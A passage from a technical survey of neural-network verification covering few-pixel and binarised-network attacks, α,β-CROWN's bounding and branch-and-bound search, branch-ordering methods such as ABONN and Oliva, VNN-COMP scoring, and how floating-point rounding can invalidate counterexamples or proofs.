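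*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for this case that groups many sets of pixels together and calculates a lower bound on the margin for the whole group. If the bound is positive, the verifier discards the group. Otherwise, it splits the group into smaller ones. If a group is down to one set of pixels and the bound still isn't positive, the verifier checks that set with a mixed-integer program that uses the encoding by Tjeng and colleagues. The program is small because only those few pixels can vary, and it either proves the set safe or returns a misclassified image.

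Deng and colleagues show images that FocusBranch verified as robust to a given number of changed pixels but that the network misclassified when one more pixel was changed. The mixed-integer program found the misclassified versions, and running the network on them confirmed the misclassification. For each image, the verification and the misclassified version together answer the nearest-violation query exactly, with distance measured in changed pixels. If no change to five pixels alters the label and some change to six does, the nearest violation is six pixels away.

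The mixed-integer program works much better here as the last step of FocusBranch than alone. In tests that allowed up to three, four, five or six changed pixels, FocusBranch verified 1,599 instances on fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. A mixed-integer program for the whole problem verified 1,245. On convolutional networks, which are more typical for images, FocusBranch verified 1,200 and the program alone verified none. Deng and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN took ten times as long as Gurobi on average for the last step on their smallest network, with three changed pixels.

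Gradient attacks are still useful for this problem. Before verification, Deng and colleagues ran σ-zero, a gradient attack designed for few-pixel changes, on all but one of their networks and skipped every image it had broken within the allowed number of pixels. The violations the mixed-integer program then found are therefore probably ones σ-zero had missed. They say FocusBranch is not built to find adversarial examples quickly, because it works through large groups first and may reach the decisive set of pixels late, so they recommend running an attack beforehand.

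### Binarised networks

In a binarised neural network, the weights are $+1$ or $-1$ and each hidden neuron outputs $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the sign of its input. These networks suit small devices because they use little memory and power. As the input changes, the output stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. PGD would therefore be stuck from any starting point, as it was at $x = -0.5$ in the example network.

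Gradient attacks get around this by replacing the sign function with a sloped line between $-1$ and $1$ and following the gradient of the altered network. Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina (2018) show in *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* that this substitution can mislead the attack. When they varied one input of a small network, the altered network's scores changed quite differently from those of the real one.

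A mixed-integer program can describe the real network, with one 0-or-1 variable per neuron. Khalil and colleagues used one to maximise the score of a target class, the runner-up on the original image, minus the score of the predicted class. If the result is positive, the input found is an adversarial example. For a network with two layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.01, the solver found the optimum in 27 seconds on average. With 200 neurons per layer it took 777 seconds, and with larger changes most runs reached the limit of 1,800 seconds and returned the best solution found by then.

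Khalil and colleagues therefore also developed IProp, which solves a series of small integer programs instead of one large one. It starts at the last hidden layer, where the weights show which value of each neuron would favour the target class. It keeps the neurons that already have the right value and picks a few others to flip, at first 5% of the layer. It then solves for the values in the previous layer that would produce as many of these target values as possible, and continues backwards until it reaches the pixels. It runs the network on the resulting image and keeps the image if the score difference has improved. After five rounds without improvement, it halves the number of neurons to flip.

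The experiments tested the methods on eight networks, ranging from two layers of 100 neurons to two layers of 500 or five layers of 100, with 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 of clothing. The baseline was an iterated gradient attack similar to PGD, and both attacks had three minutes per image. IProp changed the label of more images than the gradient attack on nearly all networks and perturbation sizes. The gradient attack hardly improved after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger perturbations. Even a misleading gradient provided a useful starting point, since initializing IProp with the result of a five-second gradient attack could raise its success rate considerably.

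This is good evidence that integer search suits binarised networks, but the comparison included only one gradient attack, and the networks were small. Also, IProp is an attack, not a verifier.

SAT solvers have an advantage when the only question is whether a violation exists, because every neuron in a binarised network is already a true-or-false variable and there is nothing to optimise. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, extended a SAT solver to handle binarised neurons directly. On their benchmark, it produced a checked proof for 99% of the queries that had no counterexample. Kim and Luedtke still prefer integer programs because the same program can limit the largest change, the total change or the straight-line distance. To improve the bounds, they go through the network layer by layer and solve a small integer program to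 test whether a neuron can change its output. If it can't, they fix its value, as Tjeng and colleagues do with a ReLU that never changes state.

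## How branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN find counterexamples

A mixed-integer solver solves a linear program at every node of its search tree. α,β-CROWN keeps the tree but replaces the linear program with a bound that takes about as long to compute as a gradient, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of cases at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by members of the tool's team, describes the usual order of the verifier's steps.

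| Step | What it does | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| gradient attack | runs PGD from many starting points | sat |
| first bound (CROWN) | computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region | unsat |
| optimised bound (α-CROWN) | tightens that bound by gradient ascent | unsat |
| branch and bound (β-CROWN) | splits the region, bounds each part and may attack it again | sat or unsat |

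α,β-CROWN moves to the next step whenever one gives no answer. It can find a counterexample at the start, before it has computed any bounds, or at the end, during branch-and-bound splitting. On smaller networks, the mixed-integer program it sometimes uses can also return one.

### The attack that comes first

MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the documentation of a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, lists the default attack settings. PGD runs before the verifier computes bounds. It takes 100 steps from each of 64 random starting points, with a step size of one eighth of the input region's width, and stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

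In an example from the same documentation, the tool checks 20 images of handwritten digits with branch and bound switched off and the number of PGD starting points raised to 100. It proves 4 images robust, finds violations for 13 and leaves 3 open. PGD, the first step, must have found all 13 counterexamples, because the only other step in that run only computes bounds.

Users change these settings between benchmarks. For the ACAS Xu networks, MathWorks lists a competition configuration that runs the attack from 10,000 starting points after computing the first bounds. With this order, the tool skips the attack whenever those bounds already prove the property.

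The settings also determine whether PGD runs again during splitting. When the tool splits the input region, the default wait before this second attack is $10^8$ seconds, more than three years, so the attack never happens with the default settings. The ACAS Xu configuration shortens the wait to 80 seconds. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe a finer attack on each subregion as a normal part of the pipeline.

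### Computing the bound

If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, the triangle relaxation from the section on SMT solvers is the smallest convex region that contains every correct input-output pair. CROWN simplifies the triangle further by keeping its upper edge and replacing its two lower edges with a single line $\alpha z$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1. Each ReLU's output then lies between two straight lines.

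CROWN starts from the formula for the margin and works backwards. If a ReLU's output has a negative coefficient, a larger output lowers the margin, so CROWN substitutes the upper line. If the coefficient is positive, it substitutes the lower line. It then replaces the ReLU inputs with their formulas in terms of the previous layer and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. It gets the range of each ReLU's input by applying the same procedure to the part of the network before that ReLU.

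In the one-input network, the first ReLU's input ranges from $-1$ to $1$ and the second's from $-1.8$ to $0.2$. The upper lines are

$$a_1 \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad a_2 \le 0.1\,(1 - x).$$

Both outputs have negative coefficients in the margin, so CROWN substitutes both upper lines:

$$m(x) \ge 1 - 0.8 \cdot \frac{x+1}{2} - 6 \cdot 0.1\,(1 - x) = 0.2x.$$

A linear function is easy to minimise over a box because each input goes to the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the upper end if it is negative. Here the minimum is $-0.2$, at $x = -1$, as in the mixed-integer program's first relaxation. Interval arithmetic gives the much looser bound of $-1$, because it combines the first ReLU's highest output, which needs $x = 1$, with the second's highest output, which needs $x = -1$.

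The input where the bound is lowest is a candidate counterexample. Running the real network at $x = -1$ gives a margin of $-0.2$, which confirms the violation.

The candidate is a real counterexample because the bound is exact at both ends of this interval. With one input and one layer of ReLUs, every ReLU's input reaches an end of its range when $x$ does, and the triangle's upper edge touches the ReLU function at those two points. The bound is loose between the ends. At $x = 0$, it is 0, while the real margin is 1. In a network with thousands of inputs and several layers, different ReLUs reach their extremes at different corners of the region, so the input where the bound is lowest is often not a violation.

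### Spurious candidates

A second small network shows how a candidate can fail. Let its margin on $[-1, 1]$ be

$$n(x) = 0.1 - 0.5x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

This equals $0.1 + 0.5|x|$, so it never falls below 0.1 and the property holds. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so CROWN uses the lower line and gets

$$n(x) \ge 0.1 + (\alpha - 0.5)\,x.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the bound is lowest at $x = -1$, where it is $-0.4$. The real margin there is 0.6, so the candidate is spurious. With $\alpha = 0$, the same thing happens at $x = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is 0.1 everywhere, which proves the property.

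α-CROWN finds good values of $\alpha$ by gradient ascent, with one or more adjustable slopes for each ReLU and 100 iterations by default. It can adjust the slopes freely because every choice between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. If the property is false, no choice can raise the bound above zero, but a tighter bound may still remove spurious candidates.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard branch-and-bound algorithm, which tests a candidate counterexample after every inconclusive bound. The test takes one run of the network. If the candidate is real, the search ends with sat. If it is spurious, the verifier discards it and splits the problem, because the bound was too loose to decide. Each split removes the approximation for one ReLU. If the verifier splits on all of them,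 the network is linear in each branch and no candidate can be spurious. Some other verifiers use a spurious candidate to choose which part of the approximation to refine.

In Li and colleagues' outline of α,β-CROWN, the attacks search for violating inputs. The outline doesn't mention testing the candidate after the first bounds are computed.

### Splitting, and carrying the split into the bound

Suppose a verifier splits on the ReLU in the second network. In the branch where the ReLU is on, the margin is exactly $0.1 + 0.5x$. Plain bound propagation still minimises this over the whole interval, and again gets a minimum of $-0.4$ at $x = -1$. But $x = -1$ is not in this branch, which only contains inputs with $x \ge 0$.

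*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the missing constraint into the bound. In this branch, $\beta x$ is never negative if $\beta \ge 0$, so subtracting it can only lower the margin:

$$n(x) \ge 0.1 + 0.5x - \beta x.$$

Setting $\beta = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.1 and closes the branch. The other branch works the same way with the sign reversed. Each split adds one such multiplier, and the verifier tunes the multipliers together with the slopes by gradient ascent, for 50 iterations by default. In a one-input network, the verifier could have shortened the interval instead. In larger networks, a ReLU's state usually depends on many inputs, and the region where it is on isn't a box.

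The multipliers also reveal empty branches. In the first network, no input switches both ReLUs on. In that branch, subtracting $\beta$ times each ReLU's input from the margin adds $0.8\beta$ to the bound for every $x$. The bound therefore rises without limit as $\beta$ grows, which is possible only if the branch contains no inputs. Without split constraints, bound propagation fails to detect many empty branches, so the verifier needs slow extra checks to stay complete.

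For networks with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input region instead. It cuts the box in two across either its longest side or the side that most influences the bound, measured by the side's length times the size of its coefficient. This suits ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so verifiers usually split on ReLUs when they check images.

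Smaller regions also help an attack. In the first network's full region, a random start leads PGD to the violation 10% of the time. This rises to 20% in the left half, $[-1, 0]$, and to 40% in the left half of that. Splitting can therefore let PGD easily find a counterexample it would probably miss otherwise, as long as the settings allow PGD to run again.

α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds further with cutting planes. These are additional linear inequalities that every real run of the network satisfies but some points in the relaxation don't. In 2025 the team added a method called Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that can't contain a counterexample. According to the team's description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), it can greatly reduce the number of branches on hard problems.

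### Why the order of the search matters

A proof has to close every branch, so the order in which the verifier visits them barely changes the total work. The order does affect how quickly the verifier finds a violation, because it determines how soon the verifier reaches a branch that contains one.

The standard algorithm puts new branches at the end of a queue and takes the next one from the front, so it finishes each level of the tree before starting the one below. If every split leaves both halves undecided and the counterexample only becomes visible after 20 splits, the algorithm bounds about a million branches before it reaches that level, whereas a search that always chose the half containing the counterexample would bound about 40.

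It isn't known in advance which half of a split contains a counterexample, but the bounds help to choose which half to search first. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the first split produces two halves with bounds of $-2$ and $-1.8$. The half with the lower bound looks further from being safe, so their method splits it first and finds a counterexample in one of its parts. The standard algorithm has to bound two more branches.

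### ABONN

Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, turned this hint into a score. For a branch whose bound $p$ is negative and whose candidate is spurious, the score is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1 - \lambda)\,\frac{p}{p_{\min}},$$

where depth is the number of splits that led to the branch, $K$ is the number of ReLUs in the network and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest bound. Fukuda and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. The second term favours branches with very negative bounds. The first favours deep branches, because each split removes some approximation, and a bound that is still negative after many splits is more likely to reflect a real violation. A branch with a positive bound scores minus infinity and one with a real counterexample scores plus infinity.

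The verifier ABONN chooses branches by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known for its use in programs that play board games. Each round of the search has three stages.

1. Starting from the whole problem, ABONN moves down through the existing splits until it reaches a branch that it hasn't split yet.
2. It splits this branch on a ReLU, bounds both halves and scores them.
3. It passes the higher of the two scores back up the tree, so that each branch carries the best score found below it.

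On the way down, ABONN doesn't simply follow the higher score. It adds a bonus to each half,

$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of branches explored so far under the parent (counting the parent itself), $n$ is the number explored under that half and $c$ is 0.2. If ABONN has explored 15 branches under one half and 5 under the other, the less explored half gets the larger bonus and wins unless its score is more than about 0.09 behind. This keeps the search from spending all its time in a part of the tree that only looks promising. The search ends when the score of the whole problem becomes plus infinity, which means sat, or minus infinity, which means unsat.

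### Order-leading exploration

Oliva, a verifier by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same score but descends the tree differently, in one of two ways. The greedy version always goes to the half with the higher score. The other version borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that makes fewer random moves as it proceeds. If the scores of the two halves differ by $d$, it picks one of them at random with probability $e^{-d/T}$ and otherwise takes the higher-scoring one. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round, which lowers this probability. A second run with a different random seed explores the tree in a different order and may find a counterexample that the first run missed.

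Both teams tested robustness on two fully connected networks for handwritten digits and three convolutional networks for small colour images, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Their baseline is the standard algorithm with the same bounds and the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split, so comparing against it isolates the effect of the search order. The table shows how many problems each program solved, by proof or counterexample.

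| Program | ABONN study: digits (216) | ABONN study: colour images (336) | Oliva study: digits (178) | Oliva study: colour images (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baseline | 154 | 76 | 161 | 115 |
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 110 | 131 | 176 |
| NeuralSAT | – | – | 153 | 190 |
| ABONN | 149 | 248 | – | – |
| Oliva, greedy | – | – | 162 | 377 |
| Oliva, annealing | – | – | 152 | 358 |

The order in which the verifier explores subproblems has little effect on the digit networks but a large effect on the larger ones. Fukuda and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 15.2 times over the baseline on digits and 24.7 times on colour images. The greedy version of Oliva reached a speed-up of 81 times, but its median was 2.2, and on one problem it took about 50 times as long as the baseline.

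Oliva is faster than the baseline mainly on false properties. For problems that ended in a counterexample, Zhang and colleagues report that the greedy version had a median speed-up of about 2.5 times on one of the colour-image networks and about 3 times on another. For problems that ended in a proof, both versions were about as fast as the baseline. The medians for counterexamples seem to exclude problems that Oliva solved but on which the baseline ran out of time.

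Fukuda and colleagues show the same comparison as box plots for two networks, without giving speed-up factors. On the digit network, ABONN's times for violations varied less than the baseline's, and the two verifiers' times for proofs were almost the same. On the colour-image network, the baseline reached its 1,000-second limit on many of the false properties, while ABONN settled them much faster. ABONN was also faster at proofs on this network, which surprised the team. They suspect that the splitting rule chose better ReLUs under the new order, which would mean that the order can also change the size of the tree.

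It is less clear whether the score predicts where the counterexamples are. At $\lambda = 0.5$, in a network with 6,756 ReLUs, 20 splits add only 0.0015 to the score, so the score depends almost entirely on the bound. Yet when Zhang and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, the average speed-up stayed between 3.4 and 4.7. At $\lambda = 1$, the size of the bound has no effect on the score, and the search goes as deep as it can. Much of the gain may therefore come from going deep early, whichever branch the search picks.

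Zhang and colleagues also compared the annealing version of Oliva with ABONN on 34 false properties. Among those that took more than 300 seconds, ABONN often found nothing while repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample. On one of them, ABONN gave no answer even when they let it run past the time limit. Part of this advantage comes from the extra computing time that repeated runs use.

The comparison with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than the one with the baseline because the experiments ran on machines with eight processor cores, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from graphics processors. The results show that a better search order finds violations sooner than a naive one, but neither team ran a gradient attack alone on the same problems, so we can't conclude that PGD would have missed those violations. BaB-Attack, which uses branch and bound purely as an attack, provides more direct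 evidence on that question.

A verifier can also choose the order in which it checks the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work by Guo and colleagues that treats each wrong label as a separate problem and starts with the labels most similar to the correct one. Ladner and colleagues list this idea among the sources for ACT, a verifier that entered the 2026 competition, along with ABONN's tree search and Oliva's randomised search.

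### How other verifiers begin

Verifiers differ in whether they attack first and which kind of attack they use. NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, first runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs. If none violates the property, it calculates the set of outputs the network can reach, starting with a rough approximation and moving to more exact ones. When the exact calculation finishes on a false property, NNV can construct the complete set of violating inputs, whereas an attack returns a single point. NNV's Python successor, n2v, uses PGD for the initial search.

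PyRAT and CORA enclose all possible outputs in zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that a computer can propagate through a network efficiently. Both tools split the problem when the enclosure is too loose. During the search, CORA also uses the output constraint to repeatedly narrow down which inputs could still be unsafe. The teams' short descriptions in the competition report mention no gradient attack. Agate, a new tool by David Shriver, runs an attack and a proof search in parallel, so neither has to come first.

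In *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) built a verifier with β-CROWN bounds to test networks trained with their own method, IBP-R. To find counterexamples, the verifier runs a gradient attack with momentum, in which each step also follows the direction of earlier steps. It repeats the attack on every property with different settings, so the search is less likely to fail because of one badly chosen step size.

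De Palma and colleagues remark that disproving a property typically means finding a counterexample with an attack. They therefore designed their training method, IBP-R, to drop its usual penalty on loose relaxations for any training image on which the attack succeeds. The penalty exists because tight relaxations make proofs faster, but a tighter relaxation is of little use when the property is false.

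## Checking a returned counterexample, and why rounding errors matter

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the input, so a bug in the search can't make a bad counterexample pass. A claimed proof is harder to check, because if a verifier returns only "unsat", its users have to trust the program. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that verifiers are complex software tuned for speed, so verifying them is usually infeasible.

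### How VNN-COMP scores answers

The competition's scoring relies on this difference. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so when tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation has to prove it. The organisers run the network on the input that the tool returned, using ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks stored in the ONNX file format. If the input violates the property, they penalise the tools that reported a proof; otherwise, they penalise the tool that returned the input. They ignore any output values in the tool's file, because some tools left them out or gave values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime.

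Penalties for wrong answers can cancel most of a verifier's score. On safeNLP, a 2026 benchmark of small sentence classifiers, the verifier nnenum earned 8,410 points for 841 correct answers but lost 8,100 for 54 wrong ones, leaving it with 310.

### How rounding can undo a counterexample

Most verification algorithms reason about real numbers, but computers keep only a limited number of digits, about 7 in single precision and 16 in double precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that rounding makes the result depend on the order of operations. In single precision, $(1 + 10^8) - 10^8$ gives 0, because rounding drops the 1 in the first step, while $1 + (10^8 - 10^8)$ gives 1. A neuron adds up many products, and different processors and software libraries add them in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs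 for the same input.

These differences matter when a counterexample lies close to the boundary between violation and compliance. In the one-input network from the earlier sections, the violation nearest to 0 is $x = -29/30$, where the margin is exactly 0. The closest single-precision number to $-29/30$ is about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ nearer to 0 and has a margin of about $+1.7 \times 10^{-7}$, so storing the counterexample in single precision turns it into an input that satisfies the property. The worst input, $x = -1$, has an exact representation and a margin of $-0.2$, which is too far below 0 for ordinary rounding errors to make it positive. A verifier that minimises the margin is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that looks for the nearest violation or stops at the first point with a margin of 0.

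### The 2025 results under two rules

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier years. They scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation in their own environment and once allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table shows the results for the main set of benchmarks.

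| Tool | Proofs, no tolerance | Proofs, tolerance $10^{-6}$ | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and when a counterexample is valid, every proof that other tools reported for the same instance counts as a wrong answer. Each tool lost as many proofs as it gained wrong answers, and the number of counterexamples credited to each tool stayed the same, so the looser rule changed the scores only by turning proofs into wrong answers. NNV lost 19 proofs and fell behind nnenum in the ranking. α,β-CROWN's own counts did not change, but its score rose to 1,600 points,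 the maximum for 16 benchmarks, because a benchmark score is relative to the best tool.

SobolBox lost the most, but its "proofs" come from sampling inputs and searching for the extremes of the output. It reports unsat if none of the outputs it has found is a violation. Its developer calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

The other tools' overturned proofs may well have been correct. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU, as it did in 2025. Both of its errors appeared only when the tolerance was applied.

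### Why a tolerance can make a true property false

Suppose the region of the one-input network is $[-0.96666, 1]$ instead of $[-1, 1]$. The lowest margin is now 0.00004, at the left end, so the property holds and a verifier can prove it. With an output tolerance of $10^{-4}$, any margin up to 0.0001 would count as a violation, including the margin of 0.00007 at $x = -0.966655$. An input tolerance of the same size would allow $x = -0.96676$, which has a negative margin, $-0.00056$, but lies outside the region. Adding either tolerance changes the problem from unsat to sat.

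Ladner and colleagues explain that under the earlier tolerances, a proof of the original property and a counterexample to a relaxed version of it could both count as correct. The organisers therefore separated the input check from the output check for 2026.

| Input | Output in the reference run | Points | Can it overturn a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfies the limits exactly | violates the property exactly | 10 | yes |
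| satisfies the limits exactly | violates it only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ | 10 | no |
| any other case | any other case | −150 | no |

The reference run always uses version 1.26.0 of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. In the example, a tool would earn 10 points for either returning the input $-0.966655$ or proving the same property, but would lose 150 for returning $-0.96676$. The rule can therefore still give points to two contradictory answers, but a borderline counterexample no longer lowers the score of a tool that proved the property.

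A counterexample placed exactly on the edge of the region can fail the strict input check because of rounding. For example, $-0.96666$ stored in single precision becomes about $-0.96666002$, which is just outside the exact limit. To avoid this, a verifier has to round such values inwards before returning them.

Checking every counterexample with the same software makes the verdict reproducible, but the reference run also has rounding errors. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and concede that a counterexample very close to the boundary could still get a different verdict in another environment. The 2025 organisers suggested research into counterexamples that remain valid across hardware platforms.

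### The 2026 penalties

The 2026 results for the main benchmarks list 955 wrong answers for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and 1 for α,β-CROWN. Four other tools have 27 in total. The published tables use the same mark for a false proof and an invalid counterexample, but some of the causes are clear from the other results.

Agate's developer attributes many of its errors to a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file. The results on safeNLP fit this account. Other tools disproved 662 properties there, and Agate received 661 penalties and no credit for any counterexample. It may have found nearly all of the violations and lost them while saving the file. But the bug can't be the whole explanation. On a benchmark about power grids, α,β-CROWN proved 62 of 69 properties and Agate received 15 penalties. At least 8 of those penalties must be for properties that α,β-CROWN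 proved, so Agate probably reported violations there that don't exist.

α,β-CROWN's only penalty was on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, for an instance that no tool settled. The penalty was almost certainly for an invalid counterexample, because a false proof is penalized only if another tool returns a valid counterexample, and none did. As a result, α,β-CROWN lost first place on that benchmark to Vibecheck, even though it had solved 59 of the 60 instances and Vibecheck had solved 53.

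NeuralSAT's errors are harder to classify. It received 86 penalties on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench. At least 58 of the 86 and all of the 8 concern properties that other tools disproved, so NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or returned an invalid counterexample to a false property. Invalid counterexamples seem more likely, because both competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, and it made only 5 errors in 2025, when the organisers allowed no tolerance. False proofs on this scale would probably have appeared then too. The stricter check of inputs and the new file format for specifications are plausible causes, but the published results don't settle the question.

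The 54 penalties for nnenum on safeNLP could be of either kind. Its team changed the code between the two competitions, so the absence of errors in 2025 is little evidence of the cause. SobolBox's 2 penalties are probably for false proofs, since it reports unsat without proving it.

### Attacks on the verifier's arithmetic

Running the network on an invalid counterexample exposes the error immediately, but a false proof caused by rounding can go unnoticed, and an attacker can deliberately look for one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, did this with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

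In small image classifiers, changing one pixel by at most a millionth made the output jump around irregularly, although no ReLU changed state. Without rounding, the output would have changed linearly. If the lowest margin in a region is smaller than these jumps, a verifier may correctly conclude that the margin is positive in real arithmetic while the program that runs the network computes a negative one.

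The attack has three steps.

1. It darkens a correctly classified image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust. A reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million would change the verdict.
2. It finds the input in the allowed region with the lowest margin. MIPVerify supplies this point itself, as a counterexample to a slightly stricter property.
3. It adds random changes of at most $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to patches of the image and keeps those that lower the margin, for up to 1,000 rounds. If a change takes a pixel outside its allowed range, the attack moves the pixel back to the nearest limit, so the image stays in the region in both single and double precision.

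Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images of digits and 32 small colour images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutions in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image although MIPVerify had reported that none existed. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases the point from the second step was already misclassified, before any random changes. Many of the other attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time, which left them with a starting point too far from the boundary.

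The darkened images are special cases, so the success rate of about a quarter doesn't measure how often a verifier is wrong about ordinary images. But such cases exist for nearly every network. If a continuous network is robust around one image and misclassifies another or gives it a different label, then the lowest margin takes arbitrarily small positive values somewhere between them.

Loose bounds give some protection against rounding errors. CROWN, the incomplete method that α,β-CROWN builds on, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. A complete verifier lacks this protection because it decides even the closest cases.

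The buffer disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built one with a neuron whose bias exactly cancels its largest possible input. In real arithmetic the neuron never switches on, and CROWN proved the network robust. In practice, rounding errors switch it on for some inputs and change the predicted class. The scores are only about $10^{-7}$, but a final layer can multiply them by $10^7$ so that they look normal. Someone who uses a verifier to vet networks from untrusted sources could therefore approve one with a hidden fault.

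This construction also undermines the simplest remedy, verifying a slightly larger region or demanding a slightly larger margin, because a network can amplify rounding errors beyond any fixed allowance. Jia and Rinard discuss three stronger remedies, each with a drawback.

- A verifier can calculate with exact fractions. This is probably too slow, and the proof then applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic.
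- A verifier can round every bound in the safe direction and allow for the rounding errors of the deployed network. The proof then depends on how that network performs its calculations, and a faster convolution method or a less precise chip may invalidate it.
- Developers can restrict weights and neuron outputs to coarse steps, so that rounding each result to the nearest step removes the error. Binarised networks are the extreme case.

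### Proofs that another program can check

Researchers have also tried to make unsat answers checkable, as counterexamples already are. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended Marabou to return a proof with each unsat answer, partly because numerical instability can make these answers wrong. The proof is a tree whose branches are the case splits, and each leaf contains the reason its case has no counterexample.

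The second small network from the section on branch and bound shows what such a leaf contains. Its margin is $n(x) = 0.1 - 0.5x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a counterexample would be an input with $n(x) \le 0$. The proof splits on the ReLU.

| Case | Condition for a violation | Step in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU on, $x \ge 0$ | $0.1 + 0.5x \le 0$ | add 0.5 times $-x \le 0$ to get $0.1 \le 0$ |
| ReLU off, $x \le 0$ | $0.1 - 0.5x \le 0$ | add 0.5 times $x \le 0$ to get $0.1 \le 0$ |

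The verifier only needs to store the split and the multiplier 0.5 for each case. A checker then confirms that the two cases cover every possibility and that each sum is a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The checker is much simpler than the verifier because it only walks through the tree and adds up inequalities. If it rejects a leaf, an SMT solver with exact arithmetic can examine that case again, and the solver's proof can replace the faulty one.

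The checker must be trustworthy too. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that calculates with rounded numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which made it possible to prove that the checking algorithm and the mathematics it relies on are correct.

Proof size remains a problem because a proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac, Barrett and colleagues point out that a method for producing short proofs of all true properties would settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP = coNP. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* reports that only a handful of attempts to produce proofs existed by 2025, and looks for ways to make the proofs smaller. The competition does not require proofs, though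 its organisers name doing so as a long-term goal.

A checked proof about the network in real arithmetic rules out errors by the verifier, but the deployed network could still violate the property because of rounding errors. If replaying a counterexample on the deployed system produces the violation, that shows the system fails with its actual rounding.

### The vision transformer benchmark

A 2026 result shows how much the scoring depends on counterexamples. The ViT benchmark has 200 robustness instances for two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built around the attention mechanism also used in language models. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200. α,β-CROWN came second with 123, followed by Vibecheck with 111, PyRAT with 70, NeuralSAT with 63 and n2v with 20. ACT scored 100 out of 100, and α,β-CROWN scored 61.5.

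No tool returned a counterexample, which is unsurprising because the α,β-CROWN team, which built the benchmark, had removed every test image for which PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example. The team also removed images that a basic bound could easily prove robust, then picked 100 of the remaining images for each network. It warned that, after this filtering, the benchmark might not expose unsound verifiers.

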